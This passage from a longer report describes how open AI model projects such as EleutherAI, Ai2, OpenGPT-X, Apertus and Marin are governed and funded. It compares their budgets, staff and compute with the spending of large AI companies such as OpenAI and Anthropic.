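| Grassroots, with a nonprofit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia; SpeakLeash's Bielik | A core group in or close to the nonprofit | By collecting data, testing models and starting projects |
| Grassroots, with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, with the company having the last word | By joining a working group |

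Nonprofit and company sponsorship are hard to tell apart. Linåker and colleagues classify Aya, which Cohere's nonprofit arm ran, as nonprofit-sponsored in one passage and company-sponsored in another.

In most of the projects, outsiders contributed little before the release, partly because expertise was scarce. But adding more experts would not necessarily help. A SpeakLeash developer thought that involving 300 people in a training run would be inefficient. The parts of a run depend closely on each other, so a volunteer who changes the training text may alter the results of everyone else's experiments. By contrast, someone who writes a new test for finished models can work alone.

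The price of computing also makes the timetable rigid. An Ai2 developer explained that partners have to agree on a collaboration before the work starts, because it changes which experiments the team will run. A good idea proposed halfway through may have to wait for the next model. The same developer said that companies guard their training methods closely and that informal conversations are much easier to arrange than formal collaborations. Security rules can also keep outsiders from using servers and databases.

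These obstacles shrink once a model is public. Adapting a finished model takes far less computing than training one, and a developer can do it without asking the original team. Masakhane, for example, took part in adapting Llama to 20 African languages. BigScience shows that outsiders can do more before release, particularly on data and design, if a sponsor organises the work around them. But BigScience needed dozens of paid staff, and Hugging Face kept control of the machines.

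The study is better evidence of how successful projects work than of why others fail. Nearly all its interviewees described their own projects, often years later, and the sample leaves out groups that collapsed before they produced anything well known. One of the four researchers also works for Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects. The finding about outsiders is still convincing, because developers at companies, institutes and volunteer groups reported similar obstacles.

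### EleutherAI's two ways of deciding

EleutherAI makes some decisions centrally and leaves others to whoever does the work. An EleutherAI developer told Linåker and colleagues that the choice depends on how many people would suffer from a mistake.

EleutherAI's core team keeps control of two software libraries. It listens to suggestions but makes the final decisions, partly to avoid breaking other people's work. Dozens of organisations use GPT-NeoX, which trains models, in their regular operations, and thousands use the LM Evaluation Harness, which tests them. If a volunteer rewords a question in the Harness to make it clearer, models may score differently on it, and researchers could no longer compare new results with old ones.

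EleutherAI lets participants organise new research projects themselves in Discord channels, because a new project has no users to protect. If it fails, the participants lose their own time and perhaps some computing. When a volunteer suggests a good idea that no employee has time for, the staff may ask that person to lead it as an official project.

The EleutherAI developer thought BigScience had relied too much on committees, which were slow and tended to produce compromises. An organiser of BigScience drew a similar lesson. BigScience's successor, BigCode, which builds models for writing software, had more direction from the start and fewer experimental working groups.

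### From volunteers to paid staff

By early 2023 EleutherAI lacked people with enough time for research, a shortage that donated machines could not solve. Many core members had taken jobs elsewhere or founded organisations. Leahy and Black, for example, had left to run Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). EleutherAI announced that its biggest obstacle was no longer access to a large model but the difficulty most contributors had in keeping up advanced research on top of a forty-hour working week.

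The group therefore became a nonprofit institute, and more than twenty regular contributors began working on research full-time. Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit took charge, with Leahy on the board. The group had begun discussing a nonprofit after Hugging Face approached it. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that becoming a nonprofit allowed the group to accept money from companies such as Hugging Face and Stability AI.

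| Backer | Who they are | What they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Technology company | Free time on its AI chips, in the hope of published research |
| CoreWeave | Cloud company | Computing, in exchange for models its customers could use |
| Stability AI | Maker of image-generating AI | Part of its computing cluster at Amazon, then funding for the institute |
| Hugging Face | Site for sharing AI models | Funding for the institute |
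| Lambda Labs | Cloud company | Early support, then funding for the institute |
| Nat Friedman | Former chief executive of GitHub | Early support, then funding for the institute |
| Canva | Design software company | Funding for the institute |

EleutherAI did not announce how much each backer gave, but one later grant is public. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose's research on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The grant averages about $660,000 a year.

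By 2025 the institute had an annual budget of under $3 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Open Philanthropy's grant could cover more than a fifth of that. The other funders named in the article were Hugging Face, Stability AI and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

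Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile by a company that sells accounting services to charities, lists annual revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000 but gives no year. It includes no data from the institute's Form 990, the tax return on which American charities report their spending. If the institute spends about as much as it receives, its assets would cover less than four months of spending.

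The cash figures probably leave out much of what EleutherAI uses, because it still borrows machines. Chip makers such as Intel and AMD have given it access to specialised hardware, and it has used Lumi, a European public supercomputer. Biderman said in a statement to the US Senate that EleutherAI shared a major grant of time on the American government's largest supercomputer with the Canadian institute Mila and the German nonprofit LAION. An institute with $3 million may therefore run experiments that need more computing than it could afford to buy.

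EleutherAI can use donated computing, but it still needs money for salaries. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired away employees for three or four times their pay. In December 2026 EleutherAI listed 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It had announced more than twenty full-time researchers in 2023, so its paid workforce seems to have shrunk while the AI industry grew.

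The institute's work has also moved away from building large models. In June 2025 it announced the first version of the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, and EvalEval, a coalition for improving how researchers test AI. EleutherAI runs a summer programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. In 2026 its safety work included protections for open-weight models, meant to withstand attempts to remove the protections through further training.

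Through *Building the Global Research Community*, EleutherAI now offers other open-science groups grants, computing and fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and manages money for a group without its own legal status. This support could spare a new volunteer group some of the difficulties EleutherAI faced before 2023.

### Whether donors steer the research

A company that pays for AI research may want results that help its business. When the institute opened, TechCrunch raised this concern about Stability AI and Hugging Face, both of which had taken large sums from investors. According to Kowatek's version of the interview, Biderman answered that EleutherAI did not build models at companies' request and that having several sponsors made it more independent.

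CoreWeave's arrangement complicates the first part of that answer, because the company had lent machines in return for models. But EleutherAI already wanted to build these models and released them to everyone, so CoreWeave gained a useful product without changing the group's aims. The second part is sound, since an institute with several funders can more easily refuse one of them, but several AI companies may share the same preferences.

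Donors would have the most to gain from influence over the Evaluation Harness, because some of them build or distribute models that it tests and would benefit if the tests favoured their products. The code is public, which makes a biased test hard to hide, and there is no sign that a donor has tried to introduce one. Public code gives less protection against donors' influence over which projects the institute starts, since a project that no one will pay for may never begin.

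Funding could have influenced EleutherAI's move from building ever-larger models to studying them. At the time, it could not match corporate budgets, and a large foundation was paying for interpretability research. Biderman says the reason was that others with far more money were already releasing large models. EleutherAI had also said in 2023 that its researchers built models mainly because they needed something to study, and their early interest in AI safety supports this account. Funding may have made the choice easier, but it probably did not create that interest.

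The best evidence of EleutherAI's independence is that Biderman refused to give up its nonprofit status in exchange for funding. Biderman said that a prominent venture capitalist had promised to raise $100 million, more than 30 times the institute's annual budget, if it did so. EleutherAI still has to reassure people who fear that companies already influence it. Charitable foundations also ask how they can be sure that it will not follow OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later created a company to attract investors.

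### AGI as a worry more than a goal

EleutherAI's stated mission is to study AI models, keep that study open to people outside a few companies, and teach the public about the technology. The mission statement does not mention AGI, but EleutherAI's members have been concerned about the possibility of very powerful AI from the beginning. They discussed alignment on Discord, published essays about it and adapted a course on AGI safety for their reading group. Phang and colleagues warned that AI could contribute to catastrophic or even existential risks (threats to humanity's survival).

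EleutherAI treats AGI mainly as a danger to prepare for. Its members built large models so that independent researchers could examine them, and its current safety research has the same purpose. Donations to the institute fund this kind of study rather than an attempt to reach AGI first.

BigScience had less to do with AGI than EleutherAI did. Its organisers cared most about including people from many countries and disciplines, and many volunteers came to learn skills or publish research. Phang and colleagues saw little or no attention to existential risk there. They were comparing BigScience with their own group, EleutherAI, but many EleutherAI members had also worked on BigScience. BigScience did consider more immediate harms, which is why BLOOM's licence limits how the model can be used.

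## Research institutes paid by governments and philanthropists

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Seattle nonprofit that builds the OLMo language models, spent $145.4 million in 2024, about fifty times EleutherAI's annual budget. Institutes like Ai2 pay researchers' salaries from gifts and public grants. Their staff can work on a model full-time for years, but only as long as a few large funders continue their support.

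### Ai2 and Paul Allen's money

Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft, set up Ai2 in 2014. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, its funding is similar to that of OpenAI, which collected about $137 million in donations in its first four years. In February 2018, Allen committed $125 million over three years, partly for a new project on common sense in machines (PR Newswire, 2018). According to Inside Philanthropy's *What's Behind Paul Allen's Big New Give for Artificial Intelligence?*, this doubled the lab's budget, which would mean an increase from about $21 million to about $42 million a year.

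The Chronicle calls the $125 million an endowment, which normally means money that an institute invests so it can spend the returns. Ai2's tax filings, in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, show no such fund.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $53.0 million | $43.6 million | $10.2 million |
| 2022 | $103.2 million | $97.3 million | $15.9 million |
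| 2023 | $110.9 million | $110.9 million | $18.1 million |
| 2024 | $205.8 million | $145.4 million | $81.5 million |

Contributions made up at least 99% of Ai2's revenue in each of these years. Its net assets would have covered two months of spending at the end of 2023 and almost seven months at the end of 2024.

More than half of Ai2's spending in 2022 went on pay. In 2024 its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, earned $2.08 million, more than two-thirds of EleutherAI's budget. Even so, Ted Schmitt, a senior director at Ai2, told the Chronicle that the institute's more advanced AI engineers could almost certainly earn more at Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

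Ai2's stated mission is to "build breakthrough AI to solve the world's biggest problems", with no mention of AGI. OLMo is used mainly by researchers who study how language models work, and Ai2 publishes far more for them than the finished model. With OLMo 3, released in November 2025, it published every stage of the training process, and users can trace the model back to its training data, according to Ai2's paper *Olmo 3*. A researcher who finds that the model repeats a false claim can search for the claim in the training text, or restart training from an earlier saved copy with different data.

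Nathan Lambert, who worked on the later stages of OLMo's training, left Ai2 in 2026 and assessed the project in *Farewell Ai2*, published in Interconnects. He wrote that the models obviously performed far worse than the best, even among models of the same size. He thought their real value was as research infrastructure, because graduate students elsewhere could use them to study questions Ai2 had no time for.

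### The award from NSF and Nvidia

In 2025 the US government's National Science Foundation announced $75 million for an Ai2 project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Nvidia added $77 million. Ai2 is to build open models for scientists that can handle images and tables as well as text. Early uses include searching for new materials and predicting what proteins do. The money also supports research teams at the University of Washington and three other American universities.

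NSF said it made the award because powerful models now cost more than university laboratories can afford. It paid through a programme for infrastructure that is too expensive for an ordinary research grant but smaller than a national facility. Spread over five years, the $152 million comes to about $30 million a year, or a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024, so the institute still needs its other funders.

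Ai2 switched on a new computing cluster for the project in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that a public funder gets more from an open laboratory than from a closed one with the same machines. It estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes on exploratory work instead of the final model. A closed company keeps the results of that work to itself, so its competitors may have to repeat the experiments.

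The figure comes from Ai2 itself, and other laboratories save money only if their models are similar enough for the results to apply. But developers do use such records. Ai2's staff, for example, used BigScience's training logs.

### Ai2 in 2026

Farhadi left Ai2 in March 2026. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told the Seattle news site GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, which companies spend billions of dollars a year on. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money.

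Microsoft then hired Farhadi and several colleagues for its Superintelligence team. GeekWire found that by May at least ten former Ai2 employees had moved there, including the core of the OLMo team. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". Ten is a small share of an institute of about 200 people, but Ai2 lost several people at once who knew how to train a large model, a skill few people have.

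A change at Ai2's main funder may have contributed. Allen's estate supported the institute after he died in 2018. Ai2 now relies mainly on the Fund for Science and Technology, which has $3.1 billion and exists because Allen left instructions for it. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the Fund was replacing Ai2's general annual budget with proposal-based funding and was expected to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the Fund said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the Fund was still developing its strategy.

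GeekWire's sources were anonymous, but their account fits the Fund for Science and Technology's description of its AI programme, which aims to use AI to improve the health of people and the planet. Ai2 had also been moving in this direction for some time. By early 2025 it was putting more effort into tools such as Skylight, which detects illegal fishing, and EarthRanger, which tracks wildlife. Schmitt told the Chronicle that companies had the money for some kinds of work and that Ai2 looked for the gaps they would leave.

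Ai2 continues to work on language models. In an interview published in May (Ai2, 2026), its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said that open models "remain fundamental". Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, returned to lead its research. In October the institute released Olmo-core 3, software for training large models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text.

On 30 November 2026 Ai2 began a week of open releases with Olmicro, a set of five models for studying how abilities develop during training. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, about a sixty-fifth as many as BLOOM. Small models suit this work because a university group can afford to retrain them many times. In late 2026 Ai2 still has a large budget and a new cluster, but it mostly builds tools for scientists and models for people to study, and its board doubts that it should compete on model size.

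### OpenGPT-X, Apertus and Marin

OpenGPT-X, the German consortium behind Teuken-7B, had a narrower aim than Ai2. It wanted to build a model for the official languages of the European Union, most of which other developers had neglected in favour of English.

Many European countries have paid for similar projects. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) lists publicly supported models for Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian, Italian and French. These models served their languages, but the projects split Europe's public computing so finely that none could train a leading model. Later projects such as Teuken therefore cover many languages at once. The largest, OpenEuroLLM, joins 20 institutions and has access to more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers, over twelve times Teuken's 800,000. Tan and colleagues, one of whom receives OpenEuroLLM funding, admit that its models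 are still unremarkable beside those of companies like DeepSeek.

Apertus is a Swiss "sovereign" model, one that a country supports so that it does not have to rely on foreign companies. After a model is trained, someone still has to pay for inference, the computing needed to answer users' questions. For Apertus, the Public AI Inference Utility covers most of this cost. It is a nonprofit that collects donated computing from several countries and lets the public use the model for free.

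Marin, which started in 2025, calls itself an open laboratory for building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. It does its research in public from the start, whereas Ai2 publishes its methods and data when a model is ready. Linåker and colleagues explain that Marin borrows the routines of open-source software. A contributor proposes a change on GitHub, where others can review the code and comment before the project accepts it. Outsiders can therefore question an experiment before it runs, and they can see the experiments that fail. EleutherAI worked in a similar way on Discord, but a chat is harder to search and check than a written proposal with the code attached.

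Funders of these projects are paying for scientific instruments, support for neglected languages or independence from foreign suppliers. None of the projects has AGI as its stated aim.

### How a grant shapes an institute

An institute with a general annual budget can change its plans partway through a project. Lambert recalls that the OLMo team meant to release OLMo 3 by June or July 2025, but then got the chance to train a larger model and released the models in November. Lambert thought the delay was worth it.

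Moving money between tasks midway through a project is harder when the grant goes to a consortium. The partners usually divide the project into work packages, each with its own tasks, budget and deadline, and sign an agreement that assigns each package to one partner. The arrangement protects the funder, who can see which partner is late. But if the partners learn midway that they need better data and less testing, they may have to renegotiate the agreement before they can move any money.

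The grant agreement also affects who can join. A grant pays named organisations, so a skilled volunteer who arrives in the second year has no share of the budget and may have no right to use the project's computers. The consortium can hire the volunteer or sign a contract with their employer, but both take time, and the volunteer may prefer to wait for the finished model and adapt it at home. This is one reason institutes get less outside help before a release than BigScience did.

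The OMAI grant runs from 15 August 2025 to 31 July 2030, according to NSF's award record, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*. The record estimates NSF's share at $75 million but lists only $18.1 million, about a quarter, as committed so far. NSF can check progress before it commits the rest, but Ai2 has to plan five years of work with most of the public money not yet committed. When the grant ends, the cluster will be more than four years old, and Ai2 will need another source of money to replace the chips or keep the staff.

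### The argument that open source must go public

In a paper subtitled "If open source is to win, it must go public", Tan and colleagues argue that open AI needs public money and public institutions because the cost of taking part differs from that of earlier open-source software.

A programmer with an ordinary computer can download an open-source program, fix a bug and submit the fix. A large AI model's licence may allow the same, but the cost prevents it. Pre-training takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers then need examples and human feedback to turn the raw model into a useful assistant, and companies mostly keep such data private. Running the model for the public takes more chips for as long as anyone uses it.

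The paper compares this to a library where the books are free, but the catalogue is so vast that nobody can find anything without hiring a guide. In practice, only people who can pay the guide can read the books.

Closed companies also learn from their users, because millions of conversations with one company's assistant can show the company where it fails. The users of an open model are spread across many hosts that rarely share what they learn. A large public service could bring this information together, but it would have to store people's conversations, and Tan and colleagues criticise companies for doing that while giving users too little control. A public service would need clear rules on consent and deletion to avoid the same problem.

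The paper compares open AI models with well-known software projects, including Linux, the operating system, and scikit-learn, a library of programs for analysing data.

| Project | What outsiders can inspect | Licence terms | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Open development | Clear | Service companies such as Red Hat; donations |
| scikit-learn | All methods and tests | Clear | Academic grants; volunteers |
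| OLMo | Training process, choice of data, documentation | Clear | Philanthropists, through a nonprofit |
| DeepSeek | Parameters and some training details | Unclear | A hedge fund |
| Llama | Limited documentation, no training data | Unclear | Meta, for strategic reasons |

OLMo is as open as Linux and scikit-learn, and its terms are as clear, but some uses of it require specialised chips, while Linux runs on a typical personal computer. If Ai2 stopped work on OLMo, volunteers could keep the existing models available but would struggle to train the next one, whereas scikit-learn's contributors could carry on with little more than their own laptops.

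The contrast is slightly overstated, because companies also employ many open-source developers, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Linux would suffer if those companies stopped contributing, but its remaining developers could still improve it one small piece at a time. Nobody can pre-train a large model that way.

Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for the whole life of a model, including its data, later training and public use. Institutions that answer to the public, such as universities, national laboratories and nonprofits, would run the models and the machines. Companies would have to make commitments on openness and safety, or at least be encouraged to.

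Many of the researchers would benefit from such a policy. Four of the eight belong to the Public AI Network, which campaigns for it, and others have built publicly funded models. But their account of the costs is sound, and Ai2's board reached a similar view of Ai2's position.

### Objections to public funding

Companies already give good models away, which is one objection to funding institutes to do so. Tan and colleagues reply that a company can stop whenever it likes. Meta has turned from Llama to closed models, and in April 2026 Alibaba ended free access to its coding assistant, Qwen Code. People who downloaded earlier models can usually keep using them, but the public loses access to newer ones, which matter more because the field moves so fast. Ai2 built Olmicro partly because language models had changed so much since EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023.

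Critics also doubt that the public would use publicly funded models. In January 2026, one version of Llama had 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, while a version of OLMo 3 had only 170,000. Tan and colleagues cite as an exception a model linking sound with text, which had 14 million monthly downloads. It came from LAION, a German nonprofit that relied on public supercomputers. This shows that public supercomputers can produce popular models, but it is weaker evidence about large language models, which take far more computing to train.

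Governments are slow buyers. Ai2's new cluster started work almost nine months into a grant of less than five years, although research under the grant had begun earlier. Tan and colleagues answer the general charge of inefficiency with public successes such as GPS and the Hubble Space Telescope. However, a nine-month delay is a larger share of a language model's useful life, because a model may be out of date in a year or two, while a telescope can serve astronomers for decades.

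Political control is another worry. NSF presented OMAI as part of the White House's AI Action Plan and spoke of "America's global AI dominance" in its announcement. There is no sign that officials have changed Ai2's research, and the promise to release everything makes it harder for one government to steer the project towards its own purposes. But a later administration with other priorities could decline to renew the grant. Tan and colleagues accept that special interests can influence public bodies. They favour joint institutions with many member countries, like the physics laboratory CERN, which no single government can redirect.

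The sums may also be too small to matter. In Europe, a dozen small grants produced a dozen modest models. Tan and colleagues suggest that governments attach conditions to what they already spend on AI products and services, rather than take money from other causes. This could bring in a lot of money, but an office that buys a chatbot for its staff wants one that works now, and may not accept a weaker product for the sake of openness.

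### Why foundations hold back

Stella Biderman told the Chronicle that when she asks large foundations to support EleutherAI, they often ask, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" Donors fear that they could fund another charity's risky early years, only for investors to take over the results.

An open laboratory can offer its donors some protection. If EleutherAI became a company, its existing models, data and software would remain free for anyone to use, and donors would lose only its future work. However, an open laboratory can still lose its staff. Ai2 is still a charity and its models are still public, but Microsoft now employs much of the team that built them.

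Some foundations think their money would make little difference to model-building. "You can't play on the capital expenditure turf," said Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network, one of EleutherAI's funders, referring to the enormous sums that companies spend on data centres. He would rather fund safety tools, such as those that detect faked videos or check models for faults. Schmidt Sciences, part of the philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, looks for projects with public benefits and no immediate commercial value. One such project, with the Louvre, uses AI to study historical paintings.

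Foundations gave more freely when the field was smaller. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences remembered AI around 2015 as "kind of sleepy", so a donor could move it forward. Researchers could then write a celebrated paper with a model trained on a laptop, according to Biderman. A grant that once funded a whole line of research would now cover a small part of one training run.

Many foundations are also more interested in using AI than in building or testing it. Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, complained that foundations were pressing the charities they support to adopt commercial AI tools when they should have been paying for safety tests.

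The Chronicle relied on interviews with a handful of funders and grantees, so it cannot show how common each of these reasons is. The question about OpenAI rests on Biderman's account. But the funders' actions fit what they said. In 2024 the Omidyar Network bought a stake in the AI company Anthropic to hold it to its ethical commitments.

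## How much less money open projects have

The leading AI companies spend from about 65 to more than 10,000 times as much a year as the open projects described so far. The lower ratio compares Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with Ai2, and the higher one compares OpenAI with EleutherAI. Even larger ratios are easy to produce because published figures for the AI industry mix several kinds of money.

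### What the figures measure

A company can raise far more than it spends. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held most of it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The money an open project raises often has to last for years. If SingularityNET spread the $36 million from its 2017 sale over eight years, it had $4.5 million a year from the sale, not much more than EleutherAI's budget.

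Some of the largest figures are estimates or accounting charges rather than money that anyone has paid. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is an estimate of the whole company's worth based on the price of a small part of it. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The charge reflected a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares. SingularityNET's token holdings raise a similar problem because their value changes with the market price.

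Even revenue is hard to compare. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. The Chinese financial site 金融界 notes this difference in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which gives revenues for the third quarter of 2026 of about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's method probably raises its reported costs too, since the partners' share must be counted as an expense.

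Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, so $6 billion spent on servers is a cost of about $1 billion a year. A company that rents its machines has little capital expenditure, however much computing it uses. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026), while its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

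Adding investment to capital expenditure counts some dollars twice. An investor may give money to OpenAI, which pays it to Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft may then spend it on a data centre. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* estimates that close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft. *How much money is going into AI*, by the tracker AIAIAI.FYI, nevertheless adds private funding to the capital expenditure of four large companies, for a total of $1.78 trillion since the start of 2025.

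Comparing donated compute with cash requires putting a price on it. The €3 million valuation of BLOOM's machine time is about €2.78 per chip-hour. At that price, Teuken-7B's 800,000 chip-hours would be worth €2.2 million. A list price shows what the project would otherwise have paid, but the lender gives up less than that if the machines would have stood idle.

When a developer publishes only the number of calculations in a training run, the estimate is rougher still. The research group Epoch AI uses this formula:

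Cost = calculations ÷ (chip's top speed per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that they achieve in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training. Training a model that needs 10^24 calculations, on chips that can each perform 9.89 × 10^14 a second, would take about 1.9 million chip-hours at 15% utilisation but 0.8 million at 35%. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost between $1.6 million and $3.7 million.

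### Corporate spending and investment

OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which took the figures from audited accounts that were leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times. Spending has since risen quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). These figures imply costs of about $21 billion in three months, not counting any expenses that the adjusted figures leave out.

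OpenAI is also raising more money. It had reportedly collected $11 billion by early November (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). A few days later, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) repeated a higher figure from CNBC. But the total was still about $11 billion on 2 December, when *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that the company had given itself more time to reach its target.

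In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion, more than half of which went to compute and infrastructure. The company raised $65 billion from private investors in May and $81.3 billion from its initial public offering in November, a record according to CBS News in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Much of this money is already committed. Tully counted $630 billion in computing contracts, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them.

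The companies that build data centres spend the most. AIAIAI.FYI calculated from company filings that the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totalled $376.1 billion in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a separate count based on the companies' quarterly results, gives a similar total of more than $515 billion for the same nine months. Amazon probably accounts for much of the difference, because Fitzgerald's figure for it includes finance leases, a way of paying for equipment over time, while the tracker counts only cash. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Some reports give a higher figure, such as the $828 billion for five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026).

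Estimates of private investment vary more. The data firm Crunchbase counted $211 billion of private funding for AI companies worldwide in 2025, according to the tracker AIAIAI.FYI. The tracker's figures for the first three quarters of 2026 add up to about $488 billion, including an estimate for the second quarter. For 2025, Stanford University's AI Index puts private investment at $344.7 billion and all corporate investment at $581.7 billion, as summarised in Tech Jack Solutions' *Stanford AI Index 2026*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives private investment as 60% of the corporate total, which is consistent with these amounts.

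The $211 billion and $344.7 billion figures probably differ because Crunchbase mainly tracks funding for start-ups, while the Stanford data also cover private-equity deals. Neither figure includes the four companies' spending on data centres. Our World in Data (2025), which republishes an earlier edition of the Stanford data, warns that the data leave out companies' internal spending, firms listed on the stock market and public funding.

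Public funding for AI is much smaller than private investment. The American government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion over the same period as the American awards. Institutes like Ai2 compete for only part of this public money, because it also funds projects unrelated to open models.

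| Who | Amount | When | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $496.7 billion | January–September 2026 | Capital expenditure |
| AI companies worldwide | $344.7 billion | 2025 | Private investment (Stanford) |
| Anthropic | $81.3 billion | November 2026 | One-off sale of shares |
| OpenAI | $34 billion | 2025 | Yearly costs |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | January–June 2026 | Half-year operating costs |
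| Ai2's OMAI project | $152 million | 2025–2030 | Five-year award from NSF and Nvidia |
| Ai2 | $145.4 million | 2024 | Yearly spending |
| Sentient Foundation | $42 million | June 2026 | Promised grants and investments |
| SingularityNET | $36 million | December 2017 | One-off sale of tokens |
| EleutherAI | Under $3 million | 2025 | Yearly budget, without donated compute |
| BLOOM | €3 million | 2022 | Donated compute, at the organisers' valuation |

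### SingularityNET's sale in minutes of capital expenditure

The top of the table makes the open projects look tiny. The first nine months of 2026 had 273 days, so the four companies' capital expenditure compares with SingularityNET's token sale as follows:

- $496.7 billion ÷ 273 days = $1.82 billion a day
- $1.82 billion ÷ 24 hours = $75.8 million an hour
- $36 million ÷ $75.8 million = 0.475 hours, or about 28 minutes

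The companies therefore spent as much as SingularityNET raised in its entire sale roughly every half hour, day and night. Using Charles Fitzgerald's higher total shortens that time by a minute, while adjusting for inflation since 2017 would lengthen it somewhat. At the same rate, the companies would take almost two hours to spend what Ai2 spent in 2024, and less than two and a half minutes to spend EleutherAI's yearly budget.

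The arithmetic is correct, but the result is a poor measure of spending on AGI research. Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $78.7 billion, including $51.1 billion for its cloud business. Much of the rest probably went to its shops and deliveries. Company filings also do not separate AI data centres from others, as AIAIAI.FYI acknowledges.

Many AI chips also run models for ordinary customers, such as a bank that uses a model to sort its documents. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and four other leading developers together probably used less than half. Leading developers also use part of their share to answer users. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, so research and training made up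 about 60% of the total.

These two estimates allow a rough correction. If half of the capital expenditure served the leading developers, and all of them divided their compute as Anthropic did, about 30% of the spending would go to research and training. The four companies would then take around an hour and a half, instead of half an hour, to spend $36 million on research. The true share could be higher in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. But the correction also counts the full cost of a chip in one year, though the chip is used for several, so it overstates yearly spending.

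### Ai2 and EleutherAI against Anthropic

Comparing whole organisations avoids most of these problems. Anthropic's 2025 figures are more suitable than its 2026 figures because they are closer in time to Ai2's latest accounts and include an estimate for research compute. Epoch AI worked out the 2025 figures from press reports before Anthropic published its prospectus, so they are approximate.

| | EleutherAI | Ai2 | Anthropic |
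|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | Under $3 million (2025 budget) | $145.4 million (2024) | About $9.7 billion (2025) |
| Staff | 15, some part-time (December 2026) | About 200 (2026) | 5,300 (September 2026) |
| Compute for research and training | Mostly donated; value unknown | Probably under $73 million (2024) | About $4.1 billion (2025) |

Anthropic spent about 67 times as much as Ai2 and more than 3,000 times as much as EleutherAI. The gap in staff is smaller, with Anthropic employing about 26 times as many people as Ai2. The gap in researchers may be smaller still, because Anthropic's 5,300 employees include salespeople and lawyers.

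Ai2's figure for compute is an upper limit. More than half of its spending in 2022 went on pay. If that was still true in 2024, less than $73 million was left for everything else, including compute and rent. On that assumption, Anthropic spent at least 56 times as much on research compute, and probably a good deal more. The OMAI award is too small to change this ratio much.

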